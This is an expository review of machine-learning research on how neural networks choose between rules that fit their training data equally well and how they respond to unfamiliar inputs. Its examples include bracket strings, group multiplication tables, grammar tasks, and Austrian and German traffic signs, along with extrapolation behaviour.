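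*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* uses strings of brackets to study how networks choose between two rules that fit their training data equally well. A counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. A nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to pair with an earlier opening one. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()", but only the counting rule accepts "))((". The researchers trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on a million strings that either satisfied both rules or broke both. The networks had one, two or three layers and were trained with different strengths of weight decay. All of them reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings that only the counting rule accepts.

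The experiment was built around two rules, but the networks' answers formed three clusters. Networks in two of the clusters followed the counting and nesting rules to varying degrees. Those in the third accepted any unfamiliar string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have been using that rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the bad training strings wrong. The researchers guess that these networks learned the rule early and later suppressed it only where it caused errors. All of the networks in this cluster had a single layer and no weight decay.

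Depth also affected which rule networks learned. Single-layer networks never learned nesting, and two-layer networks learned it more often than three-layer ones. Weight decay made runs more alike, but it favoured nesting in two-layer networks and counting in the others, so it didn't simply favour one "simplest" rule. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* reports that LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, consistently learned the hierarchical rule in a similar setting, while transformers varied in which rule they learned.

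A network can also fail such a test because it has lost the skill altogether. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), which tests small language models on grammatical rules, checks for this with control prompts on which the rule and a competing surface cue give the same answer. It counts a model as having dropped the rule only if the model still gets the control prompts right.

### Overlapping multiplication tables

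Group theory provides pairs of unambiguous rules. A *group* is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. The operation must be associative, one element must leave the others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse. A multiplication table that lists every product describes the group completely.

One way to combine two numbers from 0 to 3 is to add them and subtract 4 if the total is 4 or more. Another is to write them in binary and add them digit by digit without carrying. For 1 and 3, which are 01 and 11 in binary, the first method gives 0 and the second gives 10, or 2. The table below shows both answers for each pair of numbers for which the methods differ, with the first method's answer first.

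| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 or 0 | 3 | 0 or 2 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 2 or 0 |

The methods agree on 12 of the 16 products, and those 12 would be the training set. A network that learned them perfectly could still fill in the other four in 4^4 = 256 ways, one of which completes the first group's multiplication table and another the second's.

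A series of experiments used the same idea with larger groups. A network with one hidden layer had to predict the product of two group elements. Earlier work had shown that such networks can learn a group's whole multiplication table from a random 40 per cent of its entries, often by *grokking*, in which they first memorize the training examples and only much later start getting the rest right. In these experiments, the training set instead consisted of all the entries that two groups' tables had in common.

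| First group | Second group | Elements | Overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S_5$ | $A_5 \times Z_2$ | 120 | 55% | 100 runs: about 4% learned the first, 6% the second, 90% neither |
| $S_4$ | $A_4 \times Z_2$ | 24 | 58% | 10,000 runs: 6.5% learned the first, 0.5% the second, 93% neither |
| $Z_{48} \times Z_2$ | a twisted version of it | 96 | 75% | only the first ever learned |
| $Z_{100}$ | $Z_{50} \times Z_2$ | 100 | 51% | neither ever learned |

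$S_n$ contains all the reorderings of $n$ objects, and $A_n$ is the half of them that take an even number of swaps. $Z_n$ is addition on a clock with $n$ hours, and "$\times Z_2$" adds an independent two-way switch. In the first three pairs, one group has this independent switch, while in the other, turning on the first element's switch changes the second element before the two combine. The products therefore agree whenever the first element's switch is off, so the overlap is at least half.

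The 4 and 6 per cent for the first pair come from only 100 runs, too few to show a preference. The second pair does show a preference, by 13 to 1. In the third pair, networks learned the commutative group, in which the order of combining elements doesn't affect the result, rather than the non-commutative one.

The hand-worked example is a smaller version of the last pair, and it illustrates a possible reason for the failure. In either complete table, each answer appears four times. In the overlap, 1 and 3 still appear four times, but 0 and 2 appear only twice. Some answers are therefore rarer in the training data than in either group. The researchers suspect that this imbalance stopped networks from learning either of the 100-element groups.

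Many networks learned neither group, and this is the result that fits the few-rules claim least well. These networks were proficient on familiar data. When the researchers trained networks on a random 60 per cent of an overlap, they always went on to get the whole overlap right. Outside the overlap, the networks that had learned neither group computed a variety of functions, which generally weren't combinations of the two groups. The effective number of generalizations in the $S_4$ experiment would be about 6,400 if every such network had its own function, and about 1.3 if they all shared one. Nobody has grouped these networks by function, but the variety the researchers describe counts against the low figure.

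The claim has a partial defence. Networks that learned one of the two groups stopped changing their answers, but many that learned neither were still changing their answers outside the overlap late in training, so they had not settled on anything. Others that learned neither had settled, possibly on simple rules that the researchers didn't recognize.

### Why complexity did not predict the winner

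The researchers hoped to find a measure of a group's complexity that would predict which group networks learn. One candidate used the group's irreducible representations, the basic building blocks into which mathematicians break a group down. Each block $\rho$ has a dimension, and the measure adds up powers of these dimensions:

$$c_s(G) = \sum_{\rho} \dim(\rho)^s, \qquad s > 2$$

The measure is lowest for commutative groups, whose blocks all have dimension 1, so it correctly predicts the result for the third pair, but its prediction for the second is wrong. $S_4$ has blocks of dimension 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, while $A_4 \times Z_2$ has six of dimension 1 and two of dimension 3. With $s = 2.5$, a value that appears in a theoretical result about such networks, the total is 38.8 for $S_4$ and 37.2 for $A_4 \times Z_2$. Networks should therefore have preferred $A_4 \times Z_2$, which has the lower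 total, but they learned $S_4$ far more often.

Other measures describe the trained network instead of the group. The researchers recorded the final training loss, the overall size of the weights and the *local learning coefficient*, which is low when many changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Networks that had learned $S_4$ tended to have lower values on all three than networks that had learned $A_4 \times Z_2$. That fits the idea that training tends to find simpler solutions. But many networks that had learned neither group also had a low loss and a low coefficient. These two measures were so closely correlated that the experiment couldn't separate their effects. Because they are measured after training, they can't be used alone to predict the result for a new pair of groups.

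Every training step used all the data, so the initial weights fully determined which group each network learned. To find when this outcome became settled, the researchers added a little noise to the weights at successive checkpoints and resumed training. Early in training, the noise could change which group a network learned. It stopped having this effect well before the network's answers outside the overlap showed which group it had learned.

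Networks sometimes partly lost a rule they had learned from unambiguous data. Some networks first learned $S_5$ from a random sample of its whole table, then trained only on the overlap with $A_5 \times Z_2$. About 7 per cent of these networks partly lost $S_5$ while remaining perfect on the overlap, and a few of those later recovered it.

### Networks that learn both rules

A network can also learn both rules. In 2023, researchers trained an image classifier on blends of handwritten digits and abstract patterns. They gave each pattern a label from 0 to 9 and blended it only with digits that had the same label, so either one was enough to identify the label. The classifier reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the blends. It also scored more than 50 per cent on digits alone and on patterns alone, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. It had evidently learned something about both,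 which is hard to reconcile with a simplicity bias so strict that a network learns only the easier rule.

The researchers then tried to disable one rule and keep the other. They used a version of the network with extra training on pure digits and pure patterns. The extra training gave clearer results, but it also made both rules stronger than training on blends alone would have.

Their method relies on the curvature of the loss. If one moves a trained network's weights slightly, the loss barely changes in most directions but rises steeply in a few. The steep directions for digit images show which combinations of weights digit recognition depends on, and pattern images have steep directions of their own. (Formally, these are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.) To damage pattern recognition and spare digit recognition,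 the researchers changed the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = t\,(I - V^{\mathsf T}V)\,v$$

where $v$ is a steep direction for patterns, the rows of $V$ are the steep directions for digits, and $t$ sets the size of the change. The expression in brackets removes from $v$ any part that would affect digits. Suppose a network has three weights, digit recognition depends only on the first, and $v$ is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The formula leaves (0, 0.8, 0), so only the second weight changes.

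This worked both ways. As $t$ grew, the loss on one pure dataset rose while the loss on the other stayed low. The two rules therefore seem to occupy largely separate directions in weight space, at least in this small network. The researchers also had some success using data for only one rule, disabling that rule to expose the other.

A network that seems to have chosen one rule may have learned both. High accuracy on pure digits and pure patterns shows that both rules are present, but not which one the network follows when they conflict. Suppose a network adds up evidence, and an image blends the digit 3 with the pattern for 7. If the digit contributes 2.0 towards "3" and the pattern contributes 1.5 towards "7", the network answers "3". If these strengths are the same for every image, the network will always follow the digit, and on conflicting images it will behave exactly like a network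 that never learned the patterns. A second run with the strengths swapped will always follow the pattern, so the two runs will seem to have learned different rules even though they differ only in how strongly they weight each one.

In practice, a smudged digit might contribute only 1.0, and the first network would then follow the pattern for that image. Runs that weigh the cues differently would follow the digit on different shares of the conflicting images, so their behaviour would vary continuously. Whether researchers find two groups or a smooth range could therefore depend partly on how much each cue's strength varies across the test images. The bracket networks that looked only at the first symbol are a further complication, because a rule with no visible effect on familiar data determined their output on unfamiliar data.

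Testing a network on inputs where the two rules conflict can show that it follows one of them on that kind of input. Saying that the network has chosen that rule is riskier, because it suggests that the other rule is gone. Showing that requires evidence from inside the network or from inputs that isolate each rule.

### Earlier experiments on grammar, colour and word overlap

This design interested linguists because of a debate about how children learn grammar. To turn "the dogs that don't bark do bite" into a question, English speakers move the main verb's auxiliary to the front: "do the dogs that don't bark bite?" A simpler rule would move whichever auxiliary comes first, producing "don't the dogs that bark do bite?" Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that distinguish these rules, yet all learn the main-verb rule, so they must have an innate preference for rules based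 on sentence structure.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word, on questions that fit both the rule of moving the first auxiliary and the rule of moving the main one. They trained each architecture from 100 random initializations. When the rules gave different answers, most architectures usually moved the first auxiliary, but some usually moved the main one. Results also varied with the initialization. In one architecture, the share of questions that began with the main auxiliary ranged from 17 to 90 per cent across runs.

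Nearly all of the questions began with one of the two auxiliaries, so the networks' behaviour on the first word was easy to describe. The rest of the sentence usually contained mistakes, and almost every architecture produced close to none of the structurally correct questions in full.

In a second task, on verb agreement, all the ordinary recurrent networks made the verb agree with the nearest noun instead of the subject. Only a network built around each sentence's correct grammatical tree preferred the structural rule in both tasks, scoring 99 and 94 per cent. With incorrect trees, the scores fell to 5 and 7 per cent. McCoy and colleagues concluded that learning grammar as people do may require syntactic structure in the architecture.

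Later work has weakened that conclusion. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) trained ordinary transformers on the same question task, with 50 seeds for each version of the data. The original dataset also included statements for the network to copy unchanged, some with a clause in the middle, such as "the dogs that don't bark do bite". No seed learned the structural rule when the statements with a clause in the middle were removed, but most did when all the copied statements had one. The seemingly harmless copying task therefore influenced which rule the networks learned, even though the question examples fitted both equally well.

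With a mixture of statement types, some runs settled on one rule and others swung back and forth during training. All the stable runs ended at either 0 or 100 per cent on the test questions. This is weaker evidence for a few discrete rules than it appears, because Qin and colleagues measured stability by how much accuracy on those same test questions changed between checkpoints, and they note that the split is clear only once the unstable runs are left out. A proficiency criterion based on familiar data is supposed to prevent this kind of exclusion. The result is still some evidence, since a run could have stayed steadily at 50 per cent and none did. But it applies only to the runs that settled, even though all of the runs were perfect on familiar questions.

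*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) examines which cue image networks rely on when several predict the label equally well. The researchers trained networks on simple shapes whose colour, size, shape and orientation all indicated the same label, then tested them on new combinations of these cues. Networks with three quite different architectures relied on colour far more than on any other cue, with little variation across 10 initializations. When the researchers removed colour from the set of cues, the networks relied most on size.

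In this case the networks' order of preference did match the cues' complexity. Scimeca and colleagues measured complexity roughly, by looking for the smallest network of one type that could memorize the labels for each cue. It needed about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for size, 17,600 for shape and more than 273,000 for orientation. These gaps are very large, whereas the two groups in each multiplication-table experiment are closely related. Perhaps complexity is a good guide only when the candidates differ greatly. On photographs of faces, networks relied on ethnicity more than on gender or age, but the three cues together couldn't account for their accuracy on the training combinations, so they were probably also using some feature nobody had labelled.

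*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* found clusters among copies of BERT, a 2018 language model, that were fine-tuned with different random seeds. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "The dog scared the cat" doesn't imply "the cat scared the dog", but a model that looks only at word overlap will accept the inference because the sentences use the same words. The larger cluster used shortcuts based on grammatical structure, while the smaller one ignored word order. Error rose along the straight line between the weights of models from different clusters, which suggests that the clusters sit in separate basins of low error.

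Models near the boundary between these basins behaved a little more like those on the other side. In a related task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, some of the models near the boundary drifted into the larger group late in training, while those near the centre of either group moved further in. Two networks separated by a ridge on the straight line between them may still be connected by a curved path that avoids it. Scimeca and colleagues found such paths between networks that followed different cues, with almost no training loss anywhere along them. The networks on a path usually switched from one cue to the other only once, over a short stretch. Networks with mixed behaviour therefore exist and fit the data, but they took up only a small part of the paths.

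### How variety in the training data changes the result

Qin and colleagues also varied the number of sentence structures among the statements that the networks copied. With fewer than five structures, networks applied the structural rule only to structures they had seen. Between about five and 20, training was unstable and results differed between random seeds. With 50 or more, networks reliably learned the structural rule. The same three stages appeared when the data favoured the simpler rule, but networks ended up with that rule. So more varied structures made networks adopt a general rule, and which rule they adopted depended on the kind of sentence in the data.

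In *in-context learning*, a model works out a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. In experiments, some models doing this behave like the street-sign reader that treats an unfamiliar sign as the nearest one it knows. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) gave transformers pairs of inputs and outputs related by a linear function and asked for the next output. Each function corresponds to a direction in ten-dimensional space. The training directions all lay within a certain angle of a fixed direction, and the test directions included some almost opposite to it.

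A model could handle an unfamiliar direction by using the nearest one from training, which is about what an ideal statistician would do if certain that only the training directions were possible. This can be worse than ignoring the input. If training covered angles up to 60 degrees, a test direction at 175 degrees would be 115 degrees from the nearest known one, and the average squared error would be about 2.8, compared with 1 for always answering zero.

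The transformers didn't quite behave this way. Those trained on angles of up to about 120 degrees did well on the training directions and worse outside them. But once training covered 45 degrees or more, they beat the nearest-direction strategy on the far side. Above about 120 degrees, they did well on every direction, as if they had learned to fit any linear function. Adding noise to the outputs raised this threshold to about 135 degrees.

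These thresholds are more demanding than they sound, because in ten dimensions most directions are close to a right angle from any given one. A range of 120 degrees already includes about 94 per cent of all directions, and 135 degrees includes about 99 per cent. The remaining directions lie together in a separate region, and some are far from any familiar direction. With a range of 120 degrees, a test direction at 175 degrees is still 55 degrees from anything in training, and using the nearest known direction would give an error of about 0.85. When there were too few training functions, the networks memorized them and failed on new functions even within the familiar range.

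Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, found a similar effect with abstract patterns. A network might see "cat dog cat", which follows the pattern ABA, then "sun moon", and have to complete the same pattern with "sun". If the first three words were "cat dog dog" (ABB), the answer would be "moon". In one version of the training data, the A words and B words came from separate lists, so a network could identify the pattern by which list the third word came from, without comparing it with the other two. The test swapped the two lists.

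Networks trained on this version with a vocabulary of 100 words were nearly perfect on new examples of the familiar kind but failed the reversed test. They passed it when the vocabulary was much larger. A likely reason is that memorizing the role of each of thousands of words is harder than learning to compare three words, although the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

Li and Webb calculated the average difference in internal activity between ABA and ABB examples. They added this difference to a network's activity while it processed an example of one pattern. If the network represents the pattern separately from the words, its answer should switch to the other pattern. When words could take either role, the answer almost never switched with a vocabulary of 50 words, but it switched in 5 per cent of cases with 100 and in nearly all cases with 500 or more. With 100 words, training on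 ten patterns instead of two raised the rate from 5 to 95 per cent.

Architecture made surprisingly little difference here. Even a plain network without attention, the operation that lets a transformer compare different positions in its input, switched its answer every time in all five runs. A large vocabulary puts word-by-word memorization at a disadvantage in any architecture. Architecture mattered a great deal in the bracket and grammar results because those datasets left the rules closely matched.

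Li and Webb took most of these measurements when a network first reached 95 per cent accuracy. When networks with small vocabularies continued training long after that point, their switching rate eventually rose sharply, although their accuracy on familiar examples had been high all along.

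## What networks do with unfamiliar images and out-of-range values

With natural images, researchers usually have to infer a network's rule from its mistakes. In the street-sign example, a network could ignore the unfamiliar part of a sign or treat the sign as the most similar known one. Experiments have found something like both, as well as networks that default to an average answer, networks that extend a trend in a straight line, and cases where the answer depends mostly on the random seed.

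### Austrian and German signs

Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, came closest to testing the example directly. They trained classifiers on one country's traffic signs and tested them on another's. They used 24 signs (18 prohibitions and six warnings) in three designs: the current Austrian, the current German and a proposed new Austrian design. A program pasted each pictogram into photographs of real signs, added noise, blur, rain or some other distortion, and lowered the resolution. It distorted all three designs in the same way, so corresponding images differed only in the pictogram.

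They trained 108 networks in all. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs of one architecture.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any design | The same design | 99% |
| Current Austrian | German | 84% |
| German | Current Austrian | 82% |
| Current Austrian | New Austrian | 80% |
| German | New Austrian | 77% |
| New Austrian | German | 75% |

The networks recognized most of the foreign signs, whereas random guessing would score about 4 per cent. Their mistakes were systematic. When networks trained on German signs saw current Austrian ones, the four hardest signs accounted for about 61 per cent of all errors. The hardest was the ban on trucks with trailers, which the networks recognized only 1 per cent of the time and mistook for the ban on all trucks about 88 per cent of the time.

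That 88 per cent is an average over three runs, so every run must have made this mistake on at least 63 per cent of the images. In all three runs, then, the network usually gave the same wrong answer out of 23 possible ones. The few-rules reading predicts this kind of agreement.

Some errors, as with the trucks, confused signs that a person would also call similar, but others didn't. For example, networks often mistook the ban on motorcycles for the ban on trucks in every foreign design. To find out why, Maletzky and colleagues used a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. The networks recognized the warning about wrong-way drivers by the two cars at the bottom of the sign and ignored the car at the top and almost all of the arrow. The researchers suggest that networks make errors because a few details are enough to tell 24 pictograms apart, and a foreign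 design may lack those details. They present this as a hypothesis because highlighting can't prove why a network made an error.

If they are right, "the most similar known sign" must mean most similar in the details the network uses. People are poor judges of that. To a person, the new Austrian design probably looks more like the German one than the current Austrian design does, yet networks transferred better between German and current Austrian signs. The rule also becomes circular if we call whichever sign the network names the "most similar" one, because it then fits every possible error and predicts nothing. To test it, we would have to measure similarity first, perhaps from the network's internal activity, and then check whether the errors match.

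Unlike in the street-sign example, each foreign sign in the study had the same meaning as one of the 24 known signs, so a correct answer was always available, and no sign had text in an unknown language. Four of the signs don't exist in Germany, so the researchers made German versions of them, one of which was a copy of the Austrian sign.

### Signs from many countries

A network trained on one country's signs has seen each pictogram drawn in only one way. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, assembled more than a million images from around the world in 454 categories. To test models on Chinese signs, for example, they retrained each model without any Chinese images. Over ten tests, nine of which held out a region like this, the 19 models averaged between 88 and 94 per cent, compared with 92 to 95 per cent on ordinary test images. The two kinds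 of test used different images, so the comparison is rough, but the drop is much smaller than the one between Austria and Germany. Training on many versions of a sign seems to make a new version less unfamiliar.

Vision-language models, which process images and text together, can attempt the task without any training on sign data. Zhao and colleagues tested three fairly old, small ones this way. When given just the category names to choose from, the models were right only 7 to 14 per cent of the time. In *SignReasoner* (2026), the much larger InternVL3-78B reached 68 per cent on a test of describing complex signs.

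The text given to such a model can also be out of distribution. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scored 96 per cent after training on signs with category names alone. Its score fell to 67 per cent when Zhao and colleagues added a description of the setting and traffic rule to each name. The descriptions were correct but had not appeared in CLIP's training. A version trained with them scored 96 per cent.

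A model may also read a scene correctly but apply the wrong country's rule. *GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) asked nine vision-language models multiple-choice questions about driving in six countries without naming the country. Turning right at a red light, for instance, is often legal in China and the United States but generally illegal in Japan. Most errors came from missing local rules rather than misperceiving the scene, partly because Ma and colleagues kept only questions whose answers depend on the country. Giving the models the relevant rule recovered much of the lost accuracy. But when given a rule that didn't match the scene, they tended to follow it anyway and did much worse.

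When vision-language models misidentify the country in an image, they favour certain wrong answers. *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2025) tested models on images with misleading cues, such as flags, that pointed to another country. Many wrong answers followed the cue. Among those that didn't, OpenAI's GPT-5 favoured India (9.1 per cent) and China (6.7 per cent), and both countries were among the three most common wrong answers of every other model tested. The models share this tendency, but the percentages are too small for it to predict any single answer well.

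### One property outside its range

Foreign signs differ from familiar ones in many ways at once. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) changed one property at a time. A few numbers, such as an object's size, position and colour, completely described each image, and the networks had to recover those numbers. For example, the training data might leave out all the large objects, and the test would contain only large ones. The study trained more than 2,000 models using 17 approaches, some of which started from networks pretrained on large photo collections.

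When only the size was out of range, the models misjudged it but still got the other properties mostly right, though less consistently than usual. This supports the first response in the street-sign example, since a network can apparently keep using the familiar parts of an image when another part is new. But these models also had to give an answer for the new part, and they usually gave a value from the range they had seen.

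To describe those answers, Schott and colleagues calculated

$$r = \frac{|\text{prediction} - \text{training mean}|}{|\text{true value} - \text{training mean}|}$$

for each out-of-range value. Most results were between 0 and 1, which means that the predictions were closer to the training mean than the true values were. Suppose the training sizes run from 1 to 6 with a mean of 3.5, and the test object has size 8. A model that answers 3.5 has $r = 0$. One that answers 6, the nearest known size, has $r = 2.5/4.5$, or about 0.56. Both are within the range that Schott and colleagues found, so $r$ alone can't tell a model that gives the average from one that gives the nearest known value.

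A second result fits averaging somewhat better. On three of the four datasets, predictions for out-of-range properties were negatively correlated with the true values, at −0.48 or lower. This would happen if predictions moved back towards the mean as objects got larger, whereas always predicting the largest known size would produce no correlation.

The models also made similar mistakes. On the same three datasets, the predictions of any two models had a correlation of at least 0.57, even when the models differed in architecture and seed. The least similar pairs still differed a good deal, because at that correlation one model's predictions account for only about a third of the variation in the other's. Models with the same architecture were usually the most alike. The results were less clear on the fourth dataset, of artificially altered faces, where some models' predictions had a weak positive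 correlation with the truth.

### Nearest match or average

Experiments with curves suggest when a network will give the nearest known answer and when it will give an average. In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) trained small transformers to predict points on a curve from other points on it. They compared each network's predictions with those of an ideal statistician who knows every curve in the training distribution, weights each by how well it explains the given points, and averages the curves' predictions.

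In one experiment, all the training curves were sine waves with the same wavelength but different starting positions. Given points from a wave with a different wavelength, the network predicted an almost flat line, as the ideal statistician does, although it had seen no flat lines in training. None of the training waves fitted the points well and many fitted about equally badly, so their peaks and troughs cancelled out when averaged.

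A coin example from the same work shows how the ideal statistician can end up with the nearest match instead. Suppose the only known coins land heads 30 or 60 per cent of the time, and are equally common. The statistician now receives a fair coin, tosses it 100 times and gets 50 heads. The 60 per cent coin explains this result better by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.7}\right)^{50} \approx 790.$$

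After a few tosses, the average of the two coins is close to the truth, but more tosses make the statistician increasingly certain of the wrong coin. The same principle therefore produces a blended answer when several known possibilities explain an input about equally well, and an answer that follows one possibility when it explains the input much better than the others.

Blending can produce a useful new answer. Networks trained only on level sine waves and sloping straight lines continued a slightly sloping sine wave. This result supports the guess about blending made in the forum post on near-OOD regimes.

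Networks follow the ideal statistician only on inputs similar enough to their training data. As Müller and colleagues made the points less typical of the training curves, the network's predictions moved away from the ideal answer, and it began copying the value of the nearest point. This nearest-match response uses a point in the current input, whereas the sign reader matches a sign remembered from training.

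### Reverting to the best constant

The optimal constant solution of Kang and colleagues, or best constant for short, depends on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For squared error, the constant $c$ has to minimize

$$L(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - c)^2, \qquad L'(c) = -\frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - c).$$

The derivative is zero when $c$ is the mean of the training answers $y_i$. For a network that estimates people's ages and was trained on faces aged 20, 30 and 70, the best constant is 40.

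Most classifiers use cross-entropy, which penalizes a network according to how little probability it gave to the correct class. Let $p_k$ be the share of training examples in class $k$, and $q_k$ the probability that the constant answer gives to that class. The average loss is

$$L(q) = -\sum_k p_k \ln q_k, \qquad \text{with } \sum_k q_k = 1.$$

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one class to another can't reduce the loss, so $p_k/q_k$ must be the same for every class. Since the $p_k$ and the $q_k$ each add up to 1, that ratio is 1 and $q_k = p_k$. If three classes make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the training data, the best constant answer gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its loss is about 1.03, compared with 1.10 for giving each class a third.

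Kang and colleagues tested whether networks approach this constant as inputs become less familiar. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs and used its average confidence as a score, which runs from about 0.5 when the two sets are indistinguishable to 1 when they are fully separable. On most of their tests, the higher the score, the closer the network's outputs were to the best constant. They found this with three losses and with both images and text.

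When inputs are unfamiliar, a network's predictions could move toward the best constant prediction, or its outputs could simply shrink. These explanations look the same for a classifier whose classes are equally common, because smaller outputs also make its probabilities more even. Kang and colleagues separated them with networks that predict both a value and the uncertainty around it. The best constant prediction for these networks has a large uncertainty, and their predicted uncertainty grew as the inputs became less familiar.

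In another experiment, networks predicted the reward for each possible action, which was 1 point for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction for naming any particular class is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$. This is lower than the 0 for declining, so a network whose predictions are close to the best constants should decline. Kang and colleagues added noise to pictures of cars, and these networks declined more often as the noise increased. Ordinary classifiers, whose best constant never favours declining, almost never declined. A network's response to an unfamiliar image therefore depends partly on the loss used to train it.

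To explain this, Kang and colleagues propose that the signal from an unfamiliar input shrinks as it passes through the network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. The weights respond mainly to the few directions in which activity varies for familiar inputs. Unfamiliar inputs produce activity that lies partly outside those directions, so less of it gets through. If 60 per cent of the signal survived each of five layers, only about 8 per cent would reach the end. The output would then come mostly from the biases, and Kang and colleagues found that the biases alone gave roughly the best constant.

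The exceptions fit this explanation. Adversarial images of digits produced stronger internal signals than normal digits, and the outputs moved away from the constant. A network that estimated age from faces reverted to the constant when the images were blurred, but its estimates rose when they were speckled with noise. The researchers suspect it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can evidently activate a learned feature by accident, and the network then gives a definite answer for the wrong reason.

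For product reviews, one of the eight datasets, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar data, so this selection may have produced part of the effect on this dataset.

### Continuing in a straight line

Networks with a single number as input can behave very differently. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which compute $R(z) = \max(0, z)$. Each unit is flat up to some point and then rises in a straight line, so a network made of them draws a chain of straight pieces. The following network has six such units and imitates $x^2$ between −3 and 3:

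$$f(x) = R(x) + 2R(x-1) + 2R(x-2) + R(-x) + 2R(-x-1) + 2R(-x-2)$$

The network is exactly right at every whole number in that range and off by at most 0.25 in between. Its slope is 1 from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$ and 3 from $x = 1$ to $x = 2$. It has no corners after $x = 2$, so it follows the line $5x - 6$ for all larger $x$.

With more units, the last piece gets closer to $6x - 9$, the tangent to the curve at $x = 3$. The table compares both lines with the true curve.

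| $x$ | $x^2$ | Six-unit network | Tangent at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 15 |
| 6 | 36 | 24 | 27 |
| 10 | 100 | 44 | 51 |

The tangent falls short by $x^2 - (6x - 9) = (x-3)^2$, so the error grows with the square of the distance from the training range. A closer fit inside the range hardly reduces this error. Continuing in a straight line is an advantage if the true function is made of straight pieces and the training range includes all its corners. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exactness at Inference* that a ReLU network trained on $|x|$ continues it almost perfectly.

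They also compared trained networks that used different kinds of unit to learn $x^2$ between −3 and 3. With sigmoid units, which level off in both directions, the predictions flattened out at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU units, which are common in transformers, are flat on one side and nearly straight on the other. The GELU network's predictions kept rising on both sides, because some of its units were flat on the left and others on the right. At 200 and −200 it predicted about 1,100 and 1,200, while the correct answer is 40,000. Of 15 GELU networks of various sizes, 14 kept rising on both sides and one levelled off on the left.

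So the type of unit largely determined the shape of the continuation, and chance affected the details. The curve $x^2$ is symmetric, so the target doesn't explain the difference between 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

Rocha and colleagues argue that networks' outputs return to a constant under some conditions and rise without limit under others. Three things could explain the return to a constant. A classifier's probabilities can't exceed 1, many image networks rescale their activity between layers, and inputs with many dimensions tend to lose their signal as they pass through the network. Kang and colleagues also found a return to a constant with squared error, where nothing caps the output, and they saw the same weakening of internal signals in networks that did no rescaling. The number of input dimensions is therefore the most likely explanation.

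An image can't move very far in any one direction because each pixel has a maximum brightness. If we could keep scaling up an image's pixel values, a ReLU network's output would eventually change linearly with the scale. Rocha and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident far from their training data.

### When the seed decides

In the examples so far, someone who knew the architecture, the loss and the training data could have made a fair guess at each response, but Müller and colleagues also describe a case where they couldn't. They trained 100 small networks, differing only in seed, to answer 0 when the input was 0 and 1 when it was 1. All of them learned this, but their answers varied widely for inputs between 0 and 1. Adding a little random noise to the training inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.1, made the networks much more alike.

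The noise probably worked by forcing every network to keep outputting 0 for inputs a little above 0 and 1 for inputs a little below 1, which leaves a much narrower range in which the output can switch. It can't have worked by providing training examples in the middle, because an input of 0.5 is five standard deviations from either training value, and noise would move an example that far only about once in 3.5 million times.

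If most of the 100 networks switch once from 0 to 1, each at its own point, this result fits the few-axes version of the claim well but counts against the few-rules version. The networks would differ along a single axis, but there would be no reason for their switching points to form separate groups. Müller and colleagues conclude that networks are typically unreliable where the training distribution has no data.

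That conclusion seems too broad, since the models of Schott and colleagues had no data on large objects either, and they made similar errors. The two training sets differ in how much information they contain about the property that changes. Schott's models had to respond correctly to many sizes, so the data determined how their answers varied with size up to the edge of the training range. Müller's networks saw only two values. A feature that never varies in training, as in the weight-decay example, provides even less information.

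Runs can make the same kind of error and still differ in accuracy, so these similar errors are compatible with the seed differences that D'Amour and colleagues found. For example, if the true size is 8 and the largest known size is 6, one run might answer 5 and another 6. Both answers are within the known range, but their squared errors are 9 and 4.

Runs therefore tend to agree when an input keeps most of its familiar features, when it goes past the end of a range that the training data covered well, or when it is so degraded that little information remains. They tend to disagree when an input lies in a gap between known cases, or differs from them in a way that the training data never constrained. Runs would probably agree on a red warning triangle with a French caption, since the triangle and its pictogram are still there.

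A hand-painted notice with only French text is harder to classify. If it produces a weak signal, the runs may give almost identical probabilities and still output different labels.

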